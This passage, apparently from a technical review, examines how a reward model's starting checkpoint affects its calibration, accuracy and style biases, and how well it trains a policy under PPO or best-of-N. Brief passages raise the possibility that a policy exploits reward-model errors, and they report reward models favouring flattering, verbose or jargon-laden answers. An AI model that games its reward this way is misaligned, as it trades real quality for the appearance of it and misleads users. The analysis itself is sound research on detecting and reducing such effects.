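In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI found that post-training had worsened the calibration of the model's next-word probabilities. A reward model that starts from a chat checkpoint might inherit this poor calibration and be overconfident.

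Later work on open models suggests that preference training harms calibration more than SFT does. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares the Mistral 7B base model with two versions fine-tuned from it, one with SFT and one with SFT followed by DPO. It groups answers by meaning and checks whether the probability of each meaning matches how often that meaning is right. The base and SFT models were better calibrated than the DPO model, which was significantly miscalibrated. Even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated.

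One proposed explanation is that pretraining and SFT use a "proper" loss, which is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. If a word follows a phrase 70% of the time, the model minimizes its average loss by giving that word a probability of 70%. DPO instead widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers, and nothing in its loss makes an answer's probability match how often that answer is correct.

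The resulting errors can be large. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an ECE of 25.2% on medical exam questions for a Llama 3.1 8B model after SFT and DPO. Using a pretrained model's confidence as a guide reduced this to 5.4%, and using Gemma 3 12B reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that a DPO model is the worst calibrated of the versions it compares, and that further fine-tuning improves its calibration.

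There are good reasons to doubt that a reward model would inherit the problem. These studies measure the probabilities of words or answers, which come from the output layer that the developer throws away. The new reward head starts with random weights, and the Bradley-Terry loss that trains it is a proper loss for preferences. If judges choose the first of two answers 73% of the time, a margin of 1 gives an average loss of 0.58, while an overconfident margin of 3 gives 0.86. Training therefore pushes the margin toward 1 whichever checkpoint it started from.

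DPO's loss has the same mathematical form. It fits the probability that people prefer one answer to another, using the change in each answer's probability since the start of training as the score. DPO could therefore damage a model's next-word probabilities and still give sensible preference probabilities. One method in *RewardUQ* uses a DPO-trained model as a reward model. In the two model sizes the researchers examined most closely, this method was calibrated about as well as the others, with an ECE below 0.10.

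An older result also suggests that a new output layer can be well calibrated. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, studied BERT and RoBERTa, two early pretrained models that developers adapt to classification by adding a new output layer. On three language tasks, the models were calibrated on data like their training data, and temperature scaling reduced the remaining error. But neither model had been through chat post-training, so the result is not evidence about chat checkpoints.

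Some of the problem might still carry over. The reward model keeps the chat model's internal representations, which may already separate certain kinds of answers very widely, and one or two passes through the preference data may not correct this. A proper loss also guarantees good calibration only on average, and only given enough data similar to the training data. A model that memorizes its training pairs can drive their margins far too high. The reward model also learns the preference probabilities of whoever labelled the pairs. GPT-4o judged the Tülu 3 preference data, so a reward model perfectly calibrated to those labels could still be wrong about how often people would prefer the same answer.

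### The Ties domain

The most direct evidence on how starting checkpoints affect margins comes from the ties domain of RewardBench 2. Its prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several equally correct answers. Malik and colleagues test whether every correct answer scores above every incorrect one, and whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. They combine the two results into a single score.

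Suppose a reward model gives two correct answers, "red" and "green", scores of 3 and 2.5, and gives a wrong answer, "brown", a score of 1. It passes both tests, because both correct answers score above "brown" and the gap between them is 0.5, smaller than the 1.5 gap between "green" and "brown". If "red" scored 6 instead, the ranking would still be right, but the gap between the correct answers would grow to 3.5. Reinforcement learning might then teach the policy to say "red" every time, so Malik and colleagues want the reward to depend more on whether an answer is correct than on which correct answer it is.

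The table shows the ties scores after training on the combined Skywork and Tülu 3 data, beside the average for the other five domains.

| Starting checkpoint | Ties | Other five domains |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 54.1 | 67.1 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | 60.6 | 69.7 |
| Tülu 3 DPO | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Tülu 3 final (RLVR) | 62.8 | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 76.4 | 72.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B base | 71.1 | 67.7 |
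| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 87.6 | 70.4 |

Starting from the Instruct model instead of the base raised the ties score by 22.3 points for Llama and 16.5 for Qwen, far more than in the other domains. Ties accounts for about half of the overall gain from base to Instruct, so the case for a chat model depends partly on how much a developer cares about this domain. Malik and colleagues found that the ties score predicted the results of best-of-N sampling less well than scores in most other domains, which they attribute to the lack of a downstream test of the same skill.

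These scores are the opposite of what the worry about chat models would suggest, but they don't measure probability calibration. Both tests compare scores from the same model, so multiplying every score by ten would leave the results unchanged but make the implied probabilities much more extreme. A reward model calibrated to people's preferences can also fail the second test, because it should give a higher score to a correct answer that most people prefer to the others. Malik and colleagues report only the combined score, so some of the improvement may come from recognizing correct answers more reliably, not from better-proportioned margins.

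Llama Instruct's advantage over Tülu SFT looks reliable. It was 13.0 points with the Tülu pairs alone, 13.6 with the Skywork pairs alone and 15.8 with both. It was smaller in 70B models, where Instruct scored 88.3 and Tülu SFT 83.1. Differences among the Tülu checkpoints are less certain because each score is based on only 102 prompts, which gives it a standard error of up to 5 points.

Qwen's result is harder to trust. Its Instruct model scored 62.4 with the Tülu pairs, 56.0 with the Skywork pairs and 87.6 with both. No other 8B-class checkpoint gained more than 8 points over its score on the better single dataset. Malik and colleagues trained the Qwen base only on the combined data, so we can't tell whether the Instruct model would also have beaten the base model on either dataset alone.

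The number of training passes also affects the ties score. With the Tülu pairs, the reward model from Qwen Instruct scored 47.5 after one pass, 62.4 after two and 58.5 after three. At the highest learning rate Malik and colleagues tried, the reward model from Tülu SFT fell from 40.3 after one pass to 31.1 after three. Training settings can therefore change the ties score by about as much as the choice between a base and a chat model.

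### Studies of reward-model calibration

No published work appears to compare the ECE of Bradley-Terry reward models trained from the base, SFT and chat versions of the same model. Calibration gets little attention in general. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) observes that researchers measure reward calibration on fixed benchmarks, if at all. Its method fits two calibration parameters on a small labelled set before using a model's probabilities as rewards.

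In 2022, Anthropic published calibration curves comparing its preference models' accuracy at different margin sizes with the Bradley-Terry prediction. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. All of them started from base models that Anthropic first trained on web comparisons. The curves show that a base model can lead to a well-calibrated reward model and that the preference data affect calibration, but they include no reward models that started from SFT or chat checkpoints.

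Good calibration also had limits in Anthropic's work. On a separate set of comparisons, the largest model made three confident mistakes, each time preferring a polished but misleading answer to one that admitted ignorance. The researchers suspected that the answers in the worst case, which people had written, were unlike the model-written answers in the training data. They also warned that scores became unreliable when reinforcement learning pushed them far above the tested range.

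*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) covers more models, measuring ECE for the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, leaving out ties. For each prompt, the researchers convert the four scores into probabilities that each answer is the best one. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This relationship was strongest in focus and safety, and weakest in mathematics and precise instruction following, where a small error can make an answer wrong. The paper shows individual results only for the ten best-calibrated models and doesn't group them by starting checkpoint, so it doesn't show whether chat starts improve calibration. If they improve accuracy, the overall pattern might suggest that they improve calibration too.

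Its printed formula divides each raw score by the sum of the four scores, whereas Bradley-Terry training implies taking the exponential of each score first. For scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the printed formula gives the best answer 50% and the exponential version gives 53%. Adding 100 to every score should change nothing, but the printed formula then gives the best answer about 25%. The formula may only be shorthand, but if the researchers calculated the results this way, the ECE values would depend on arbitrary offsets.

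*RewardUQ* compares ordinary Qwen3 models with Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models built from Qwen3 as starting points, but it doesn't compare base, supervised fine-tuned and chat checkpoints. Starting from the Skywork models gave higher accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) was mostly below 0.10 in both groups, but the researchers chose training settings partly by requiring an ECE of at most 0.05 on validation data, which could have hidden a difference. The smaller models' probabilities also clustered around 50%, where a low ECE is easy to achieve.

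## Results when the reward model trains a policy

The most accurate reward model isn't always the best one for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train copies of the same policy. Those that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores but improved the policy by at most 2.3 points. Most of those from the policy's own post-training lineage were less accurate but improved the policy by 5.4 to 6.6 points.

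### The PPO runs

Every run trained Tülu 3 8B SFT as the policy, with prompts from the Tülu 3 preference data. For each run, the researchers averaged the best checkpoint's scores on nine tests from the Tülu 3 evaluation suite. The policy scored 54.1 before training. Tülu 3 8B DPO, which the Allen Institute trained from the same SFT checkpoint without a reward model, scores 60.3.

The last column of the table gives the results when the reward models instead chose the best of 16 answers from the untrained policy. These averages come from a different set of seven tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

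| Starting checkpoint | Preference data | Runs | RewardBench 2 | After PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT | Tülu 3 | 6 | 49.8–60.0 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.6 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | Tülu 3 and Skywork | 1 | 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| Tülu 3 final (RLVR) | Tülu 3 and Skywork | 2 | 64.8–68.7 | 59.8–59.9 | 51.7–52.4 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | Skywork | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 | 1 | 69.4 | 56.4 | 54.7 |
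| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 and Skywork | 2 | 71.9–72.9 | 54.5–55.8 | 55.7–56.4 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | Tülu 3 with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |

In the first three rows, the reward model's accuracy made almost no difference to the policy's score. The reward models scored from 49.8 to 68.7 on RewardBench 2, but the nine policies finished within 1.2 points of each other, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6. Accuracy mattered mainly at the bottom of the range, where the researchers had deliberately made the reward models bad by flipping preference labels. The worst of these lowered the policy's score to 38.0.

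The stage of Tülu training also made little difference. With the combined data, policies trained with reward models from the final Tülu checkpoint scored 59.8 and 59.9, compared with 60.4 with the reward model from the SFT checkpoint. This gap is weak evidence of an effect of the checkpoint, because the reward models from the final checkpoint used a different learning rate and repeated runs with the same listed settings differed by about a point. The researchers didn't run PPO with a reward model from the DPO checkpoint.

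Lineage made a much larger difference. The fairest comparisons are between reward models trained on the same data, at the same learning rate, for a single pass. With the Tülu pairs alone, the policy scored 59.5 and 60.3 using two reward models from Tülu SFT, and 56.4 using the one from Llama Instruct. With the combined data, it scored 60.4 using the one from Tülu SFT, and 54.5 and 55.8 using two from Llama Instruct. The best of the three Llama Instruct reward models did no better than one with flipped labels, which also brought the policy to 56.4 despite scoring only 42.0 on the benchmark.

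Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama Instruct runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the original policy (a weight of 0.0325 instead of 0.05), and the gap remained. They also tested the 17 reward models on other benchmarks and found a similar pattern. On the original RewardBench, for example, the Llama Instruct reward models had the three highest scores.

### Best-of-N reverses the order

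The three Llama Instruct reward models were the top three in best-of-16 sampling, where they judged answers from Tülu 3 8B SFT, the same model that PPO trained. They therefore identified that model's better answers well, even though they worked poorly as the reward for training it to write more such answers.

The size of the scores could explain this, as could the policy's drift toward unfamiliar answers, which the reward model may score less reliably. Both factors matter only in PPO.

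Results for the two could also differ with another policy. Malik and colleagues tried generating the 16 answers with stronger models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but so many answers were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. They therefore used only Tülu SFT in the main experiment.

### The effect of the preference data

A second, smaller effect came from the training pairs. The two reward models trained only on Skywork pairs both started from Tülu SFT, but the policy scored 57.0 and 58.5 with them, lower than with the other reward models that started from that checkpoint and used unflipped labels. In the matched comparison, the policy scored 58.5 with the Skywork pairs and 59.5 and 60.3 with the Tülu pairs.

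Malik and colleagues attribute this to a prompt mismatch, because PPO used prompts from the Tülu data. The Tülu set is also more than three times as large as the other dataset, and it includes answers written by Tülu SFT, so its reward models were trained to judge answers from this particular policy.

Unlike the lineage effect, this effect also appears in best-of-16 sampling, where the Skywork-only reward models scored 49.2 and 50.0, so they seem to have been worse at judging the policy's answers in general. The Llama Instruct reward models can't have had this problem, because all three were trained on the Tülu pairs.

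### Why lineage might matter

The PPO results seem to fit Meta's argument for Llama 2 that a reward model should have the same knowledge as the policy, but their cause must be something that differs after pretraining, because Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and so have the same knowledge from pretraining. If the Llama Instruct reward model lacked knowledge that the policy had, it should also have done worse than the Tülu SFT one on factuality and in best-of-16 sampling. It didn't, and with the combined data it scored slightly higher on factuality.

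The Llama Instruct reward models may have steered the policy toward a kind of answer that suits Llama Instruct better than Tülu, since reward models slightly favour answers from their own lineage. Alternatively, PPO may have exploited errors in their scores, or their signal may have been too weak, so the policy learned slowly. One score for the best checkpoint can't separate these explanations, but training curves could help.

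The cause could also be technical. If Malik and colleagues initialized PPO's value model from the reward model, as in Tülu 3, changing the reward model's lineage also changed the value model's, and a worse value model could impair training even if the rewards were good. Best-of-N has no value model, so this problem wouldn't affect it. Another possible cause is the chat template. PPO software often passes the policy's tokens, including the template, directly to the reward model, and a template that the reward model hadn't trained on could distort its scores.

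The most useful missing experiment is the reverse one, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the policy. If a reward model from Llama Instruct then did better than one from Tülu SFT, matching lineages would clearly matter. If it did worse again, the problem would be Llama Instruct as a starting checkpoint for PPO reward models. The existing evidence comes from a single policy and three reward models, none of them from Qwen or other families, because the researchers only used reward models with the policy's tokenizer.

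### Reward variance

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* gives a mathematical reason why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly. It depends on the reward variance, which measures how much the scores vary among the policy's own answers to one prompt:

$$\text{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}\left[(r(x,y) - \bar r(x))^2\right]$$

Here *y* is an answer that the policy writes to prompt *x*, *r* is its score, and *r̄* is the average score of the policy's answers to that prompt. Suppose the policy gives two answers equally often. A reward model that scores them 1 and 0 produces scores with a variance of 0.25, while one that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 produces scores with a variance of 0.0001. Both models rank the answers correctly, so they would make the same choice in best-of-N sampling.

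Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that score above the average for their prompt and lowers the probability of those below it. The size of each change depends on the answer's distance from the average, so the second reward model hardly changes the policy. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance falls to an eighth, this minimum time doubles.

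The researchers first put every reward model on the same scale, because multiplying all of a model's scores by 10 would raise the variance a hundredfold. They collected 10 answers to each of 500 prompts and divided each model's scores by the standard deviation of its 5,000 scores. The average reward variance is then roughly the share of the total variation that lies between answers to the same prompt, and the rest lies between prompts. For example, a reward model might score all answers about cooking higher than all answers about tax, which doesn't help the policy choose between two answers about tax.

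For their main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on example answers and used the resulting SFT model as the policy. To avoid collecting human judgments, they treated the scores of ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models from the SFT model, varying the share of prompts whose preference pairs came from the policy rather than from existing answers in the UltraFeedback dataset. They also made an artificial reward model by dividing the true reward by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which lowered the variance without changing any rankings.

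| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Artificial, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The experiments used RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO that has no value model, to train the policy. The policy improved much more slowly with the artificial reward model than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, policies trained on imperfect rewards stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

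After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's answers correlated at −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, including one designed to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, the correlation for variance was only 0.41, and it fell to 0.26 when that policy's SFT stage used the reward models' training data.

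The experiment also suggests a reason for the weak PPO results with Skywork data. The reward model that had never trained on the policy's answers was the best of the five on UltraFeedback answers but the worst on the policy's own, and it had the lowest variance. A reward model trained only on Skywork pairs similarly hasn't trained on Tülu SFT's answers before it judges them.

### Different policies, different reward models

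Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. For example, a reward model might give a high score only to answer A, even though answer B is also excellent. A policy that sometimes writes A will learn quickly from it. An equally good policy that writes B but almost never A will get nearly the same low score every time and learn almost nothing. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the best reward model can therefore change with the policy.

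Another test of this used four public reward models and six policies. The table shows how much each combination raised the true reward, again measured by ArmoRM. The first two reward models scored highest on RewardBench (90.9% and 88.4%), followed by RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5%) and RM-Gemma-2B (65.4%).

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B SFT | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
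| Pythia 2.8B SFT | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 1B SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 3B SFT | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model varies with the policy, but it isn't always from the policy's model family. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was best for three of the four Llama 3.2 policies, but also for the unrelated Pythia 2.8B. Its lead for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. For Llama 3.2 3B SFT, the unrelated Gemma reward models produced about 90% as much improvement as GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. In the PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues, by contrast, the Llama Instruct reward models produced less than half as much improvement as matched Tülu reward models.

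A shared family didn't noticeably raise the variance either. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had a variance of 0.528 with Pythia 1B and 0.562 with Llama 3.2 1B SFT. The variance of GRM-Gemma-2-2B, which shares a family with neither policy, rose more between the two, from 0.405 to 0.500. Low variance could still explain the poor PPO results with Llama Instruct reward models, but Malik and colleagues didn't measure it, and these figures give no reason to expect that a difference in lineage would cause it.

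High reward variance alone doesn't ensure better answers. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with every policy, and its scores rose the most during training, but it was the least accurate of the four reward models, and the higher scores often didn't mean better answers.

### When a reward error does harm

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) extend this work in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* by asking which reward errors hurt training. Errors on answers that the policy almost never generates have little effect. Errors on frequent answers matter more, and some of them improve training.

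In a simplified model of training, the push on an answer is its probability multiplied by how far its score exceeds the average. Suppose the average is 0.2, a mediocre answer has a probability of 50% and a score of 0.4, and the best answer has a probability of 5% and a score of 1. The push is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the mediocre answer and 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 for the best one, so the policy moves toward the mediocre answer first and can stay there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer a very low score would speed up training.

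Benchmark accuracy counts all these errors equally. Shang and colleagues tested accuracy measures that weight each error by its likely harm to a particular policy. For Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these usually predicted RLHF results better than plain accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes weak. A Llama Instruct reward model could therefore make fewer errors than a Tülu reward model but more of the errors that harm Tülu SFT. Nobody has checked whether this is true of the 17 reward models.

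### Other tests across lineages

No 2026 study appears to have repeated the lineage comparison directly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest test in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. They also trained Tülu 3 8B SFT, using 17 reward models built on various models and GRPO, another algorithm without a value model. The reward models' accuracy on the paper's benchmark of cultural knowledge and values explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' scores on cultural tasks, while accuracy on a translated version of RewardBench explained less than 10%. If lineage mattered as much as it did in the PPO experiments, predicting the results this well from any accuracy benchmark should have been hard. But the main results don't separate the reward models by lineage, and cultural tasks may behave differently from mathematics or instruction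 following.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports a possible counterexample that does use PPO. Its POLAR-7B reward model raised a Llama 3.1 policy's average on 20 benchmarks by 9.0%. POLAR-7B had its own large-scale pretraining as a reward model, and Llama 3.1 has no 7B version, so the two almost certainly come from different lineages. That policy was 6.7% better than one trained with a version of WorldPM-72B, which is built on Qwen, and this implies that WorldPM improved the policy by only about 2%. A reward model from another family can evidently work well with PPO, but large size and extensive training don't guarantee that it will.

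Lineage may matter less when the reward model only has to rank answers. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a Gemma-based Skywork reward model compared pairs of answers from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which then trained on the pairs with DPO. Qwen's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, rose from 33.5% to 44.8%, but its strictest score on IFEval, which tests precise instructions, fell from 72.5% to 68.0%. There was no Qwen-based reward model for comparison, so the drop may be unrelated to lineage.

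Malik and colleagues advise developers to adapt the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own training setup rather than simply download the model. This precaution takes fairly little extra work for a developer who already has the policy's SFT checkpoint. It is less clear whether the base model behind that checkpoint would work as well. PPO worked with Anthropic's preference models and UltraRM, which started from base models, but none of the 17 reward models in these experiments started from one, so the experiments don't directly compare base and SFT starts.

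## Whether chat models pass on their style

Chat models have recognizable habits, which may include writing long answers, favouring bulleted lists or beginning by praising the question. A reward model that starts from a chat model could inherit a bias toward these habits and reward them more than its preference data alone would lead it to. Malik and colleagues found modest evidence of a similar effect, with their reward models slightly favouring answers from the model family they had started from. But research suggests that length and formatting biases come mainly from the preference data, and reward models can develop style biases without starting from a finished chat model.

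### Three possible sources of a style bias

The labels can be biased. If people tend to choose the longer of two equally good answers, the reward model learns to reward length itself. A reward model can learn the biases of an AI labeller, such as GPT-4o in the Tülu 3 data, in the same way.

The answers can mislead a reward model even when every label is right. Suppose a strong model wrote half the answers in a dataset and always used headings, while a weak model wrote the other half in plain paragraphs. Careful annotators would usually choose the strong model's answers for their content, but the reward model could predict most of those choices from the headings alone.

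The starting checkpoint could also contribute, but only indirectly, because the new reward head learns from the preference data which answers are good. Post-training taught a chat model to write good answers in a particular style, so its hidden state may represent good answers and answers in that style in similar ways. A head that learns to reward good answers would then partly reward the style too.

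To measure the checkpoint's contribution, a researcher could take an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, write a restyled version *y′* with the same content, and calculate the average difference in reward:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y') - r(x, y)\right]$$

The hypothesis is that *S* is larger for a reward model started from a chat model than for one started from its base model, when both train on the same pairs and *y′* is in the chat model's style. Because the labels and answers are the same for both, they can't explain a difference on their own.

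### Answers from the same family

Malik and colleagues came closest to testing this by examining whether reward models favour answers from their own model family. They used 977 prompts with answers from eight models and compared how highly different reward models ranked each model's answers.

They used ranks because different reward models score on different scales. Ranks also separate favouritism from quality. Suppose reward models from Llama Instruct place Llama's answers third on average, while those from Qwen place the same answers fourth. The quality of Llama's answers can't explain the difference, because both groups judged the same text. But ranks ignore the size of the margins, so they don't show how much extra reward an answer gets.

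Each family slightly favored answers from its own "base model", Malik and colleagues' term for the starting checkpoint, whether or not it has been post-trained. This remained true when they separated the reward models by training data. They needed this check because the Tülu preference pairs include some of Tülu's answers, so training on those pairs might have led reward models to favor Tülu.

It is less clear which stage of training causes the lean. Malik and colleagues trained some reward models from the Llama and Qwen base models, but they grouped these results by family and didn't specify whether those reward models were included. The best evidence is that reward models trained from Tülu and Llama Instruct leaned toward different answers. Because the two share a base model, the difference probably comes from post-training. Pretraining could still contribute to the difference between Llama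 and Qwen, as it seems to for differences in values.

Even if post-training causes the lean, the reason may be content rather than style. A reward model that starts from Llama Instruct may share its factual errors and so fail to penalize them. It may also agree with Llama Instruct about which requests to refuse. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare answers with the same content in different styles.

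The lean towards Llama's answers probably doesn't explain much of Llama Instruct's high accuracy on RewardBench 2. In most domains, the right and wrong answers come from the same pool of models. This lean would help only if Llama had written a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. It could matter more in PPO, where it is one possible cause of the lineage effect.

### Favourites that reward models share

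Comparing model families can reveal only their differences. If every chat model passed on a preference for bulleted lists, all the reward models trained from them would rank answers with lists highly, and no family would stand out.

Reward models seem to favour some of the same language models. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025) used five public reward models (three built on Llama, one on Mistral and one on Qwen) to score many language models' answers to the 805 questions in AlpacaEval. They compared the average scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. The scores and ratings agreed fairly well overall, but the reward models overrated some language models, including Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a Gemma chat model with additional preference training. They sometimes scored this model above others that people clearly preferred.

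The researchers measured this by comparing the Gemma model with GPT-4o-mini. *P* is the Gemma model's expected win rate according to the Arena ratings, and *P̂* is the average probability of winning that the reward model's margins imply:

$$\text{mismatch} = \frac{|\hat{P} - P|}{\max(P,\ 1-P)}$$

If people would prefer the Gemma model 40% of the time and the reward model implies 70%, the mismatch is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. The reward models built on Llama and Mistral had mismatches between 0.51 and 0.64, and the one built on Qwen had 0.16. The Qwen figure doesn't necessarily indicate less bias, because *P̂* depends on the size of the margins as well as their direction. A reward model with very small margins would imply a win rate near 50% whichever model it preferred.

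None of the five reward models was built on Gemma, so they weren't overrating models from their own family. Zhu and colleagues point out that the overrated models had all been through preference optimization. That training may teach a model to write in ways that many reward models score highly, whichever models they were built on. The shared preference could come from similar training data, from habits common to most chat models, or both.

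### When style outweighs correctness

RM-Bench, the benchmark used in *RM-R1*, tests the effect of length and formatting more directly. It has right and wrong answers in several styles, from short and plain to long and heavily formatted. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy comparisons and the wrong answer has it in the Hard ones, so a reward model that ignored style would do equally well on both.

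Zhu and colleagues report results for the same five reward models, before and after training meant to stop them overrating the Gemma model.

| Reward model | Hard, before | Easy, before | Hard, after | Easy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Llama 3.1 8B) | 47.5% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 89.4% |
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | 44.9% | 86.5% | 45.4% | 87.5% |
| GRM (Llama 3 8B) | 49.6% | 82.2% | 48.3% | 84.9% |
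| RM-Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 88.3% | 36.3% | 89.5% |
| BTRM (Qwen2 7B) | 37.1% | 90.7% | 34.8% | 92.1% |

All five reward models initially scored below 50% on the Hard comparisons, so they chose the elaborate wrong answer more often than the plain right one. Their scores on Easy and Hard differed by 33 to 54 points. Two of the models built on Llama 3 had gaps of 33 and 42 points, so model family isn't the only influence on the gap. The five models differ in training data and method as well as starting checkpoint, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

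The additional training didn't remove the style bias. For each of 20,000 prompts, Zhu and colleagues generated one answer with the Gemma model and one with GPT-4o-mini. They adjusted the reward model's scores for all the Gemma answers by the same amount, so that the average win rate matched the Arena ratings. They then labelled the pairs with the adjusted scores and trained the reward model on them. This raised the Skywork model's accuracy in RM-Bench's Chat section from 68.7% to 73.9%, compared with 68.9% after training on unadjusted labels. They conclude that their method makes reward models more robust to style. But the gap between Easy and Hard grew in four of the five models, so correcting how a reward model scores one model's answers doesn't necessarily correct how it scores length and formatting.

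### How preference data teach style

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) traced style biases to preference data. They examined length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they used 100 questions and created pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because GPT-4o had rewritten both answers in the pair, its own phrasing was less likely to distort the comparison.

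Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models based on Gemma 2 and Llama 3. The reward models' choices differed from the majority's in 39.4% of pairs on average. The rate was over half for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% for structure. Both the models and the people strongly preferred structured answers, so the models' preference alone isn't evidence of a fault.

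All four reward models had trained on the Skywork preference data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that dataset, when only one answer was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. In the rewritten pairs, where other differences were small, people preferred structure more strongly than in the Skywork data, so the Skywork labels probably reflect a real liking for structure. People preferred jargon less strongly in the rewritten pairs, which suggests that jargon in the Skywork data often appeared in answers that were better for other reasons. The reward models may have learned to reward the jargon itself.

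Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that reward models amplify these patterns. Across the rewritten pairs, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. This shows that the models often favour features people don't like, but it doesn't show how strongly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a feature that appears in the chosen answer 54.4% of the time is worth a margin of only 0.18:

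$$m = \log\frac{0.544}{0.456} \approx 0.18$$

If two answers differ only in that one uses jargon, a reward model that has learned exactly this margin will always score the one with jargon higher. It will look extremely biased if researchers count only its choices, even though it gives that answer just a 54% chance of being better. The corresponding margin for structure is 0.64. To find out whether the starting checkpoint adds a bias beyond what the model learns from the data, researchers would have to compare the sizes of the margins as well as the choices.

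The biases were at least partly reversible. The researchers took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and trained the reward models on the new pairs along with some Chatbot Arena data. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, while RewardBench scores hardly changed. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the models hadn't overvalued these features before and now penalized them too heavily.

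These results show that a developer can reduce a style bias by changing the data, whatever caused the bias. They don't show that the original data caused all of it, because better data could also correct a bias that came from the starting checkpoint. The researchers didn't vary the checkpoint while keeping the data the same, or compare base and chat checkpoints.

### Style bias without a finished chat model

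A reward model can acquire a strong bias toward particular authors from its own training. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) gave the Llama 3.2 1B base model one pass of SFT on the chosen answers in a preference dataset, then trained it as a reward model on the same dataset. Their main dataset, PRISM, has about 58,000 preference pairs from 1,396 people, with answers from 21 language models.

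To distinguish memorized preferences from general ones, the researchers trained 25 reward models on different parts of the data, so that each pair was in the training data for 20 models and absent for the other five. If the 20 models assign a 90% probability to the correct choice and the other five assign 40%, the 20 have memorized that pair. If both groups assign 90%, the 20 could have predicted the choice correctly without training on that pair.

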